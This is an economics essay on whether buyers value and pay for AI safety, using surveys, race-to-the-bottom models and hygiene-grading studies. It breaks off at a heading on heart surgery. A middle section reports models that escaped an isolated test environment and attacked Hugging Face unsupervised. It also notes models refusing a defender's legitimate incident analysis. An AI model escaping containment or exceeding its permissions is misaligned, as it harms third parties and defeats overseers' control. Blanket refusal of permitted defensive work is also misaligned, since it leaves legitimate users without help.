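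Respondents valued avoiding human review at $9.45 a month for tasks they did not consider sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. People weighing real consequences would care more about avoiding review of sensitive tasks, so the difference is some evidence that respondents did not choose at random.

The dollar amounts are less reliable, because they depend on how strongly respondents reacted to imaginary prices. A promise of no human review raised the chance of people choosing a plan by 11.6 percentage points, while each extra dollar a month lowered it by only about one point. If real subscribers, who have to pay, reacted twice as strongly to price, the promise would be worth half as much, about $5.60 a month. The estimates also leave out choices in which people rejected both plans, so they describe people who would buy some plan.

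More than 80 percent of respondents said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. About 60 percent did not know whether their assistant's maker trained models on their conversations. Those who knew used more protective tools, such as temporary chats and deleting their history. Knowing predicted the use of these tools better than a one-point rise in concern on a five-point scale. Zou concludes that users lack information more than they lack concern. But people who care a lot about privacy are also more likely to look up the policy, so telling everyone about it might change behaviour less than the correlation suggests.

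Survey respondents also ranked providers by trust. Among the 592 who ranked both, 59 percent put Anthropic's Claude above OpenAI's ChatGPT. Claude also ranked above Google's Gemini, 66 percent to 34. Yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7 percent of users, compared with 58 percent for ChatGPT and 25 percent for Gemini.

Users may still value trust. Many of them barely know Claude, and only 41 percent of people who had heard of it but did not use it put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. Using Claude may build trust, or people who trust it may be more likely to start using it. Someone who trusts Claude most may also consider ChatGPT trustworthy enough and have no reason to switch. Claude's skill seems to explain its large share in coding, where it was the main assistant for 33 percent of people's tasks, compared with 39 percent for ChatGPT.

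Privacy is only one part of safety, and unlike resistance to misuse, it mainly protects the buyer. Price was still the main reason for 38 percent of the choices in the survey, more than any single privacy feature.

### Ethical principles without a price

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) included safety in a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. The experiment covered 11 principles that appear in published codes of AI ethics, including non-maleficence, which means avoiding harm and includes safety and security. Each participant imagined using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education, and chose 11 times between two systems that each displayed four of the principles.

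On average, people cared most about privacy, followed by fairness, transparency, trust and non-maleficence (avoiding harm), in that order. But the differences were small. The estimates imply that 54 percent of people would choose a system that promised to avoid harm over an otherwise identical one that promised solidarity, the principle people valued least. If the first system promised privacy instead, 56 percent would choose it.

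As with bids for insurance against rare losses, these averages describe few participants well. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants statistically into four groups of people who made similar choices. The group they called safety conscious made up 8 percent of the sample, and 89 percent of its members would choose the system that avoids harm over the one that promises solidarity. In the largest group, 47 percent of the sample, barely more than half would.

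Responsibility, meaning that somebody answers for mistakes, was the only principle that clearly affected the largest group's choices. Carroll and colleagues therefore call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members leave ethical matters to regulators. But people who clicked through the 11 abstract choices without much thought would produce nearly the same pattern.

Avoiding harm counted about twice as much as average when people imagined medical diagnosis and treatment, and about a third as much as average when they imagined a bank loan, where a mistake rarely injures anyone. This is consistent with buyers thinking about consequences. Because none of the systems had a price, the experiment can show how people rank safety against privacy, but not whether they would pay for either.

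### When privacy and safety conflict

Customers who pay to prevent people from reading their conversations may also get less safety. Suppliers look for misuse partly by storing and examining what customers type, because some attacks only show up across many requests. For example, an attacker may try hundreds of slightly different prompts, each of which looks harmless on its own, until one gets past the safeguards.

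The Indian newspaper Business Standard described how AI companies handled this conflict in the contracts they offered businesses in August 2026. In July, Anthropic had announced that it would keep prompts and answers for 30 days when customers used its most capable models, including customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Its staff cannot read this material by default, but they can review it through a controlled process if an automated system flags it.

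OpenAI promised eligible business customers that it would keep none of their data and that its staff would never see it. It was testing a system that looks for suspicious patterns across requests and sends OpenAI only a short signal about the type of activity. If this works, customers could have both privacy and monitoring. But customers cannot check either promise from outside, so they still have to trust OpenAI.

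Business Standard also lists questions companies need to ask before choosing a supplier, all of them about the companies' own data. They include how long the supplier keeps the data, who can see it, whether it is used for training and whether safety monitoring creates exceptions. A company asking these questions treats monitoring as a risk to its secrets. The attacks that monitoring prevents mostly harm others, so the company may value the protection correctly and still choose the supplier that monitors least.

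### The attack on Hugging Face

Refusals create a similar conflict, which one company faced during an emergency. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

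Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the request because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Zhipu AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it on their own computers without the supplier's involvement.

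The refusals were a defect that Hugging Face could see immediately, at a moment when speed mattered. It could not see their benefit, which was fewer successful attacks on other organisations. Suppose safeguards wrongly block 50 of a security team's requests each month, and each blocked request costs $20 of staff time. The safeguards also prevent $5,000 of damage a month to other companies. Like the buyer of the softer bonnet, the team would make no mistake by paying up to $1,000 a month extra for a model without the safeguards, even though they prevent more damage than they cost.

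Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, responded to the episode by saying that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions. He is not neutral, because Hugging Face has long argued for open models. An industry coalition led by the chipmaker Nvidia made a similar case in late July, saying that defenders should be able to inspect advanced AI and run it on their own equipment. Critics of open models reply that users can sometimes remove the safeguards and that nobody can recall every copy of a model that turns out to be dangerous. Again, much of the risk that comes with the buyer's control falls on other people.

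Suppliers can reduce the conflict by checking who their customers are. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported on 22 July that OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models' security capabilities. An analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird told CNA that American companies should replace blanket refusals with controlled access. Controlled access would make safeguards less of a burden for defenders who pass the check, but a small firm under attack may not have time to apply.

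The attack also illustrates how hard it is to trace a safety failure to a supplier. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed several days later that an internal investigation had traced it to two of its own models. Without that investigation, other companies would have learned that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but not which supplier to avoid. Hugging Face was not buying the models that attacked it, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a different supplier.

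### Safety, capability or price

Some people in business expect safety to win customers. *Making AI trustworthy does not constrain growth*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, argued that companies will not hand their data and decisions to models they do not trust. Drawing on its author's conversations with large Asian companies, it said these companies wanted transparency and controls before connecting an AI agent to payroll or customer records. Such a company may well pay for controls, because it would bear the consequences of a payroll mistake itself. The piece added that slowing development of the most advanced models would not by itself reassure a chief executive, even if it made the models safer.

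If safety wins business customers, we should expect some to pay more for a safer system that is otherwise no better, or to leave a supplier after a serious failure. The cases that companies have made public mostly suggest other motives.

| Company | What it did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the break-in | American models refused the task |
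| Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company | Moved work to Chinese open-weight models | Cut AI spending nearly in half while usage rose |
| Lindy, an AI startup | Moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek | Could save millions |
| Modal, an AI infrastructure company | Used leading models to look for security flaws | They find flaws well and partly replace expensive consultants |

The first three rows come from CNA and Straight Arrow News. Lindy's move is the most direct evidence against the claim, because Lindy left Anthropic even though Anthropic is one of the industry's most outspoken companies on safety. However, Lindy's choice came before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show how buyers reacted to the attack.

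Chinese models could also be much cheaper than comparable American ones. Straight Arrow News reported prices as low as 18 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with about $4 for the American models. At these prices, a company that uses ten billion tokens a month would pay $1,800 instead of $40,000. If it switches, it must value everything it prefers about the American model, including quality, safety and where its data goes, at less than $38,200 a month. So a company might switch even if it valued safety alone at $30,000 a month.

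The switches show that safety did not outweigh a very large saving, but not whether buyers undervalue safety. A company that kept paying $4 because it trusted its supplier would have had nothing to announce, so such buyers are harder to find in the news. Airbnb uses some Chinese models, but said that most of its AI runs on American ones and that it gets the Chinese ones through approved American vendors. In April, congressional committees had opened an investigation into its use of Chinese AI, so its caution may be as much about politics as about safety.

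Changes in spending after the attack are also hard to interpret. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, cited a report by Ramp, a company that manages business spending, that AI spending per employee dipped in August. Some companies may have become nervous about AI agents, but companies were also learning to use AI more cheaply. Uber used up its AI budget a few months into the year and later said that its cost per 1,000 model requests had fallen almost 34 percent from its peak while usage kept rising. OpenAI had also lowered the price of some models. Any of these changes could explain the dip, and total spending per employee does not show whether customers switched to a safer supplier.

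The founders whom Dotan and colleagues interviewed in September treated the uproar over AI safety as a cybersecurity problem. Besides Modal, Dotan and colleagues described Town, an AI assistant company whose co-founder said continuous security monitoring used to be too expensive but had become worth buying. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the sellers, so a scare about dangerous models can increase demand for the models that caused it. The buyers are paying for a model's ability to find flaws in their own software, and a model that is better at this would also be more useful to an attacker.

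## How buyers' valuations shape suppliers' investment in safety

A supplier improves a product's safety if it expects to earn back the cost. Its return on an improvement is:

share of buyers who notice × m × benefit per buyer × number of buyers + avoided liability + avoided loss of reputation

Everything before the first plus sign is the extra money buyers will pay. Suppose a product has a million buyers, and an improvement spares each of them $5 of expected harm and spares other people $5 of harm for each product sold. The improvement is worth $10 million to society. If half the buyers notice it and m is 0.6, buyers will pay an extra 0.5 × 0.6 × $5 × 1,000,000, or $1.5 million. If the improvement costs $2 million, the supplier will leave it out unless liability or reputation makes up the difference.

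The table shows what buyers would pay if they noticed more or misjudged less.

| Buyers | Amount they will pay | Share of the social gain |
|---|---|---|
| Half notice, m is 0.6 | $1.5 million | 15% |
| Half notice, m is 1 | $2.5 million | 25% |
| All notice, m is 0.6 | $3 million | 30% |
| All notice, m is 1 | $5 million | 50% |

Better information and judgment can more than triple the supplier's return, but they cannot raise it above $5 million, because the other half of the benefit goes to people who don't buy the product.

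The formula can count the same mistake twice. In one of Allcott's examples, 60 percent of buyers value a benefit in full and the rest ignore it, which gives an average ratio of 0.6. That average already includes the share who notice, so multiplying it by 0.6 again would wrongly give 0.36. The value of m therefore has to come from buyers who know about the feature. The last two terms can also overlap with the rest, since buyers who expect compensation after an accident will pay less to prevent one.

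A supplier may also be unable to collect all that buyers are willing to pay for safety. If rivals can copy a safety improvement within a few months, competition will push the extra price down to the extra cost. And a supplier that charges everyone the same price can't collect the full amount that the buyers who care most would pay.

### The buyers who are about to leave

*Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) shows how a firm with market power chooses quality when it charges every buyer the same price. The firm can raise its price until its least keen customers, the marginal buyers, are about to leave. An improvement therefore lets it raise the price only by as much as those buyers value the improvement, and the price does not reflect how much it is worth to everyone else.

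Suppose a heater costs $20 to make. A thousand keen buyers would pay $140 for it and a thousand marginal buyers would pay $100. The maker earns the most, $160,000, by charging everyone $100. An automatic cut-off would add $15 to the cost of each heater. It is worth $40 to each keen buyer and $5 to each marginal one, so fitting it to every heater would create $45,000 of value at a cost of $30,000. But to keep all its customers, the maker could charge only $105, and its profit would fall to $140,000. Selling only to the keen buyers at $180 would bring in a profit of $145,000. The maker therefore leaves out the cut-off, even though every buyer values it correctly.

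The maker can also spend too much on safety. If the cut-off is worth $5 to each keen buyer and $40 to each marginal one, the maker can raise its price to $140 without losing any buyers. It would fit the cut-off even at a cost of $25 a heater, although the total cost of $50,000 would exceed the cut-off's $45,000 value to buyers. Sibly (2003), in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, notes that Spence and Eytan Sheshinski both found that a monopolist's quality could be above or below the efficient level.

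The effect on AI safety therefore depends on who the marginal customers are. Large companies that won't connect an AI agent to their payroll until they trust it are marginal customers who care a great deal about safety, so a developer that wants their business has reason to invest more in safety than its existing customers would demand. The developer has little reason to do so if the marginal customers are startups comparing prices per token.

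A heater maker could avoid the problem by selling the cut-off as an option. It could charge keen buyers $140 for a heater with the cut-off and everyone else $100 for one without, and earn $185,000. AI developers can do this with some protections, such as stricter data handling for business customers. It is harder with a model's trained behaviour, because every customer uses the same trained model.

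Sibly's own contribution concerns benefits that don't affect how much people buy. For example, a household may value high water pressure in case firefighters need it, but it doesn't use more water as a result. A water company that charges by the litre earns nothing from this part of the benefit, so under fairly ordinary assumptions about costs, it supplies less pressure than would be efficient. Protection against rare AI failures is similar when customers pay by the token. A firm that processes 10,000 invoices a month needs about the same number of tokens whether or not the model would ever pay a fraudulent one.

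The comparison works only for customers who will stay whatever happens. A household can't easily change its water company, but a firm worried about fraud can switch AI suppliers or stop using AI for invoices.

### Repeat business as a guarantee

In 1981 the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued that sellers can supply good quality even when buyers can't check it before buying and no court will enforce it. This works if the price is higher than the cost of making the good product and customers stop buying from a seller that cheats. The seller then stays honest to keep its future profits.

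Suppose a boiler maker can build a safe boiler for $850 or an unsafe one for $500. If he switches to unsafe boilers without telling anyone, he saves $350 on each boiler he sells until customers find out. If they find out within a year and never buy from him again, then at an interest rate of 10 percent he does at least as well by staying honest as long as he earns at least $35 on each safe boiler, because $35 a year forever is worth $350 today. A price of $885 is therefore enough to keep him honest, and buyers who value a safe boiler at $1,000 will pay it. They should distrust a price of $860, because a $10 margin is too small to deter him from switching.

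Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers discover poor quality after one purchase and tell each other. If each year brings only some chance of discovery, the margin has to be larger:

required margin = interest rate × saving from cheating ÷ yearly chance of discovery

| Yearly chance that buyers find out | Margin needed | Price needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $35 | $885 |
| 50% | $70 | $920 |
| 10% | $350 | $1,200 |
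| 1% | $3,500 | $4,350 |

Nobody will pay more than $1,000, so reputation keeps this maker honest only if buyers have at least a 23 percent chance of finding out each year. For a defect that causes one accident in many thousands of uses, that chance depends on whether someone collects and publishes accident reports.

Undervaluation can also prevent the arrangement from working. If buyers value an unsafe boiler at $600 and will pay only $240 more for a safe one, they will pay at most $840 for it, which is less than it costs to make. Suppliers then cannot earn a margin on safe boilers, however quickly buyers would detect cheating.

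The seller must also expect to be in business for a long time. A company has little future profit to lose if it is close to bankruptcy or expects its next product to make its current reputation irrelevant. The premium also has to survive competition from newcomers. Klein and Leffler argued that firms spend the premium on advertising, brand names and other assets that would be worthless if customers left. These assets show buyers that the firm has something to lose, and their cost discourages newcomers.

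### What a scandal costs the company responsible

Evidence from recalls suggests that reputation distinguishes careful companies from careless ones less well than this theory requires. A recall deters carelessness only to the extent that the company would have lost less by being more careful. In the toy scare of 2007, Mattel's sales fell by less than those of manufacturers with no recalls, so a clean record brought no visible reward at the company level.

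Sales of the recalled types of toy fell by about 30 percent, which was a stronger deterrent. If one of these types would normally have brought in $10 million over Christmas at a 20 percent profit margin, the company would have lost about $600,000 in profit. A maker comparing that loss with the cost of testing its paint would also have to account for the chance that nobody would discover the lead.

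A company that causes a safety scandal bears only part of the damage, and the rest falls on its competitors. Suppose a scandal at one of ten equal-sized companies costs the industry $100 million in profits, spread evenly. The company that caused it loses $10 million, so its incentive to prevent the scandal is only a tenth of what would be best for the industry as a whole. Its rivals would be willing to pay it to be more careful, but no market exists for this.

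*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists reputation, sales, liability and regulation among the forces that lead companies to make safe products. It also cites a 2006 study by Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild as evidence that the link between safety failures and lost reputation may not be straightforward. Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI, thought these incentives were weaker for AI companies than for other companies because customers can't evaluate a complex model and developers may be too confident about it.

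### Developers and the companies that use their models

Most people encounter an AI model through a deployer, a company that builds the model into its own service. Tsoy (2026) models this chain mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One developer supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes does harm, for instance by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. Only the deployers face fines or lost reputation from these accidents.

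The developer moves first, choosing how much safety data to collect and train on. Each deployer then bargains with the developer over the fee, decides how much further safety training to do with its own data, and competes for customers. More data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the last. The developer's data helps every deployer, but it fits each deployer's business less well than that deployer's own data.

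In this model, competition leads deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can serve more customers, including some it takes from rivals. The deployer gains from taking those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. Suppose there are five deployers, their services are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each deployer uses about 53 percent more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit.

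Deployers don't necessarily invest too much, because the industry's profits leave out what customers gain from lower prices and greater output. When Tsoy's formulas include those gains, the five deployers use about 3 percent too little data, while nine would use about 2 percent too much. This broader measure still omits the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix and finds that it doesn't always justify more investment, because a safer service attracts more use, which can bring more accidents.

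The developer has a weaker incentive to collect data because it shares the benefit with deployers when they bargain over fees. Suppose it gets half the benefit through a fixed subscription and must collect four times as much data to double the protection. It then collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profits, as long as deployers are still doing their own safety training.

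Customers are no less safe as a result, because the deployers make up the difference. But this is wasteful, because each deployer pays separately for protection that the developer could have provided to all of them at once. If there are enough deployers, the developer may do so much safety training that they stop doing their own. The developer alone then determines how safe the service is, and it may be less safe than the industry itself would want.

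In the model, buyers' mistakes change how much an accident costs the deployer. Suppose this cost comes entirely from customers' reactions, and customers react only 30 percent as strongly as they should, as in the opening example where half notice and m is 0.6. With the same diminishing returns as before, deployers would use about 45 percent less safety data and accidents would be about 83 percent more frequent. Investment falls by less than the 70 percent drop in customers' reactions because the first protections are the most effective and remain worth buying.

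These results depend on the assumptions that deployers are identical and that the AI system can't give one of them enough of an advantage to drive the others out. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk and covers only less serious errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. We can therefore learn little from the model about a developer's incentive to prevent a system from escaping its control. It applies best to errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, which happen often enough for a deployer to count them.

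### When developers race

Tsoy's main model has a single developer, so it leaves out the possibility that developers will cut safety work to beat each other to market. Askell and colleagues argue that this can happen even if every developer would prefer a safer outcome, provided that being first is worth a lot and safety work slows development.

Suppose two developers are competing for a market worth $100 million to whoever gets there first. If both run safety tests, each has an even chance of winning and expects $50 million. If one skips the tests, its chance rises to 80 percent, but winning is worth only $70 million because an untested system costs its maker $30 million in accidents, lawsuits and lost customers. It expects $56 million, and its rival expects $20 million. If both skip the tests, each again has an even chance and expects $35 million.

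Each developer makes more by skipping the tests: $56 million instead of $50 million if the other runs them, and $35 million instead of $20 million if the other skips them. Both therefore skip the tests, and each ends up $15 million worse off than if both had run them. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because each company does what is best for itself and all of them lose.

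If customers noticed failures more often or cared more about them, the $30 million penalty might rise to $50 million. A developer that skipped its tests while its rival ran them would then expect only $40 million, so it would run its own tests if it expected its rival to do the same. If it expected the rival to skip them, it would still skip them too, because it would expect $25 million from skipping and $20 million from testing. At a penalty of $80 million, it would do better by running the tests whatever the rival did.

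Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust each other, share large gains if they all cooperate, lose little if a rival betrays them, gain little by betraying a rival, and share large losses if nobody cooperates. Cooperation here means keeping up an agreed level of safety work, and companies can still compete on everything else. In the example, a $50 million penalty makes betrayal unprofitable, but the two developers still need to trust each other.

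Launching first is also valuable in the drug industry, yet drug companies do not routinely cut safety until winning is barely worthwhile. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers together make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of failures. They also acknowledge that their central assumption, that launching first is an advantage, may be wrong. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Even in a race, a leader that is far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed than one with a rival close behind.

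### Launching now or testing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, examines the narrower decision of whether to launch a system now or spend a period testing it. Each of two companies has a system that might be unsafe. Launching an unsafe system causes a catastrophe, and the company pays for part of the damage. A launch reveals whether the system is safe, and the company can withdraw an unsafe one before it does further harm. A company that waits can run a test, which may miss the problem. If only one company launches early and its system proves safe, that company keeps more than half the market when the other enters.

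Suppose each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and there is a 72 percent chance that both are safe. A safe system earns $100 million per period for a company with the market to itself, an unsafe one costs its maker $450 million, and testing always catches the problem. A company that launches early keeps 75 percent of the market. Launching early without a test loses $10 million on average in the first period, because the expected earnings are $80 million and the expected loss is $90 million. The table shows one company's expected profit over both periods, weighted equally.

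| What this company does | If its rival waits | If its rival launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Tests first | $44 million | $26 million |
| Launches early | $52 million | $39 million |

Launching early is more profitable whatever the rival does, so both companies launch untested systems and earn $39 million each instead of $44 million. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Each company launches early because doing so gives it an extra quarter of the market in the 72 percent of cases where both systems turn out to be safe, not because it is more optimistic about its system.

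The outcome depends on the size of this advantage. If the early company kept only 60 percent of the market, launching alone would earn it about $41 million, less than the $44 million it would earn if both companies waited. But if its rival launched early, it would do better to launch too, since waiting would leave it with about $37 million. The companies could therefore both wait or both launch early, depending on whether each feared that the other would launch.

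In the same example, whether a promise to test before launching is credible depends on the early company's share. If that share is 75 percent, a developer would want to break the promise even if its rival kept the same one. If it is 60 percent, each developer would keep the promise as long as it believed the other would. In both cases, a developer that promised unconditionally to wait would lose money if its rival launched.

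Liability alone doesn't solve the problem. In the model, the two companies would choose what is best for society if they decided together and their liability equaled the damage to society divided by one plus the consumer benefit per dollar of profit. The $450 million in the example is the right amount if a catastrophe does $900 million of damage and consumers gain as much from a safe system as the company earns. Even then, the companies race when they decide separately.

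Competition can also make companies wait too long to launch. Suppose the two companies' systems are so similar that either both are unsafe or neither is, and that tests are unreliable. Each company can then learn whether its own system is safe by watching its rival's launch. Suppose also that the chance of a problem is 28 percent, a test catches it 75 percent of the time, an unsafe system costs $400 million, and a company that launches early keeps 55 percent of the market. A company then loses about $0.4 million if it launches alone, but earns $32 million if it waits while its rival launches. Both wait and earn $11.5 million each, although they would earn $16 million each by launching together. Whether this delay is bad for everyone else depends on how much of the damage from unsafe systems the companies don't pay for.

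Customers don't judge safety for themselves in this model, but their preferences may make the race worse. Choi and colleagues point out that the early company's advantage can include a premium for a system that has already proved safe. It is sensible for customers to prefer such a system, but in this model a company gets a good safety record by launching early, so the premium gives it a reason to expose the public to the risk sooner.

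The model also assumes that a company can end a catastrophe by withdrawing its product. This assumption fits a faulty medical chatbot better than an AI system that has copied itself onto other computers or helped someone make a weapon.

### Comparing the models with developers' conduct

If these models are right, developers should resist slowing down alone and be more willing to slow down together. Developers were saying roughly this in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that the leading AI companies were proposing more independent oversight to bring about a slowdown. At the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and faced pressure to justify those valuations by continuing to improve their models. An open letter in March 2023, which Choi and colleagues cite, had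 asked every laboratory to pause the training of the most powerful systems at once, for at least six months. More than 33,000 people signed it.

Support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence for the models, because it has other explanations. Outside evaluation costs a large company proportionally less than a small one, and a company that expects regulation may want to shape it. Some people at these companies may also be worried. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to staff at AI companies, told Mills that employees were continually asking whether they should stop. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit because that is the worst case, not because they believe it. They warn that treating companies this way can help to make the assumption true.

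Mills also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. Investors will want a return on that money, which makes delay expensive. But the models depend on how much a developer gains by launching a month earlier, and total spending doesn't show that.

The evidence on the value of launching first is mixed. Choi and colleagues list several reasons to expect a large advantage. Early users supply data that improves the model, a developer can use its own best model to build the next one, and customers who have built their work around one system find it hard to switch. The paper also cites researchers who think user data may help little when rivals can get similar data or when models quickly stop learning from it. Some customers, such as Lindy, have found it easy to switch suppliers. If most customers could do the same, launching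 first would bring little lasting advantage, and developers would have less reason to cut safety work to launch sooner. But developers would also find it harder to earn the steady margin that, in Klein and Leffler's account, makes a good reputation worth protecting.

Lindy's move is also relevant to Tsoy's model, in which deployers that use an open-weight model get less safety training in total because no developer has an incentive to add more for them. This assumes that the open model starts with no more safety training than the developer's model would have had before the developer's extra investment. According to Mills, some customers consider open-weight models safer.

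Some people who work on AI safety argue that the attack on Hugging Face raised commercial incentives for safety. In the formula, it would do so mainly by raising the share of buyers who notice. If that share rose from 50 to 80 percent in the opening example, buyers would pay $2.4 million instead of $1.5 million. But the little evidence available suggests that buyers mainly wanted to protect their own software, which gives developers little reason to prevent their models from attacking organisations that aren't customers.

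The effect may also be temporary, because it probably depends on news coverage, as it did with toy recalls, and that coverage fades. A developer that prevents small, visible failures can reduce demand for safety, because it also prevents the news that makes customers worry about larger failures.

### Why informed buyers would still underpay for protection against catastrophe

Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of the world's 8 billion people $10,000 on average, or $80 trillion in total. A safeguard that lowers its probability by 1 in 100,000 is worth $800 million. Each person's share is 10 cents, so a million buyers who notice the safeguard and fully value their own protection would together gain $100,000, or 1/8,000 of the safeguard's value.

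A self-interested buyer should offer less than 10 cents for a safeguard against catastrophe. A heater's cut-off protects her only if she buys a heater that has one, but the safeguard protects her whether or not she buys the model. If she chooses a careless developer instead, her subscription is only a millionth of its business, so her choice adds little to the risk. Offering almost nothing is therefore not a mistake by her own standards, and her valuation ratio is still 1.

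She might offer more if she also cared about other people. Suppose her subscription adds one millionth to the chance that the developer can afford the safeguard. If she cared about every stranger as much as herself, she would value that effect at a millionth of $800 million, or $800. If she gave strangers a thousandth of the weight she gives herself, she would value it at about 80 cents. Some customers might therefore pay noticeably more for a developer they trusted to prevent catastrophes.

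But such a buyer has little reason to act on her concern by choosing a careful supplier. Developers can share safety research at almost no cost, so a dollar spent on research they can all use may reduce the risk more than a dollar paid to one careful company. A business that wanted to reduce the risk could buy the cheapest adequate model and donate the savings to such research.

The other terms in the formula are also weaker for catastrophes. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so one worth $1 trillion that caused $80 trillion of harm would avoid paying for almost 99 percent of it. Askell and colleagues note that companies may give too little weight to extreme risks for this reason, and that people not yet born can't sue or stop buying. A company's reputation suffers only after a failure, which is too late if the damage is irreversible. If one developer suddenly got far ahead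 of the rest, as some researchers expect, it might no longer need to worry about repeat business.

Ordinary customers pay for some of this protection when it also makes the product better. A company will pay for a model that doesn't secretly use the company's computers for unauthorised tasks, and a developer that prevents this also lowers the larger risk. Work that no customer would miss, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, depends most on money from other sources.

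## Labels, audits, liability and minimum standards

When buyers will not pay for enough safety, governments can act on suppliers. Labels and audits give buyers information they could not collect themselves. Liability makes sellers pay for harm their products do, and minimum standards take unsafe products off the market whatever buyers think of them. The best option depends on why buyers will not pay enough.

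Suppose a safety feature costs the seller $350 to fit, and the four buyers would each pay no more than $240 for it. With a trusted label, the doubter, who could not check the seller's claim, would buy the feature, but the misjudger, who underestimates the risk, still would not. If the seller had to compensate the misjudger for accidents, it would expect to pay $400 without the feature, so fitting it would be cheaper. The softer bonnet mainly protects strangers, so buyers would not pay $350 for it even with a label or a right to compensation. The seller would fit it if it had to compensate injured pedestrians.

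| Remedy | Buyers cannot see the quality | Buyers misjudge the risk | Harm falls on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or audit | Works if buyers trust and understand it | Helps buyers who had overlooked the risk | Little effect |
| Seller compensates injured customers | Works if customers can trace the harm | Works | Little effect |
| Seller compensates injured strangers | Little effect | Little effect | Works if the seller can pay |
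| Minimum standard | Works for whatever inspectors can check | Works | Works |

The minimum standard looks best in the table only because the table leaves out the regulator's mistakes. For example, a rule requiring the feature would force it on the light driver, who is right to refuse it at $350.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county introduced cards that showed the result of a restaurant's latest hygiene inspection. Restaurants that scored 90 or more got an A, those in the 80s a B and those in the 70s a C, while those below 70 got a card showing only the score. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners had not seen what they found. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the cards at once, while others let owners choose for several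 months.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie studied the inspection and sales-tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Once restaurants had to display the cards, an A raised revenue by 5.7 percent and a B by 0.7 percent, while a C lowered it by 1 percent. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth about $13,000 more in annual sales than a B. If a third of that were profit, an owner would gain by improving from a B to an A whenever it cost less than about $4,300 a year.

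Restaurant owners seem to have responded, as inspection scores rose by 4.4 points where displaying grades was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary. The small gap fits the theory that good sellers will disclose their quality without being forced to, but Jin and Leslie warned that restaurants in cities with voluntary display may have expected a compulsory rule soon.

Inspectors may have become more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business, so higher scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness and estimated that the grades reduced them by 20 percent.

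That estimate has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used hospital data going back to 1983 and found that southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness there was already falling. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, it produced nearly the same drop.

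In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that the decline held relative to the rest of California but reported that it was insignificant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. For this to explain the insignificant result, restaurants without cards would have had to improve about as much as restaurants with them.

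Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still evidence that diners' spending responded to the cards and that owners earned better grades. It is unclear whether fewer people fell ill as a result. This uncertainty matters beyond Los Angeles because nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the debates Ho and colleagues identified.

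### Report cards for heart surgery

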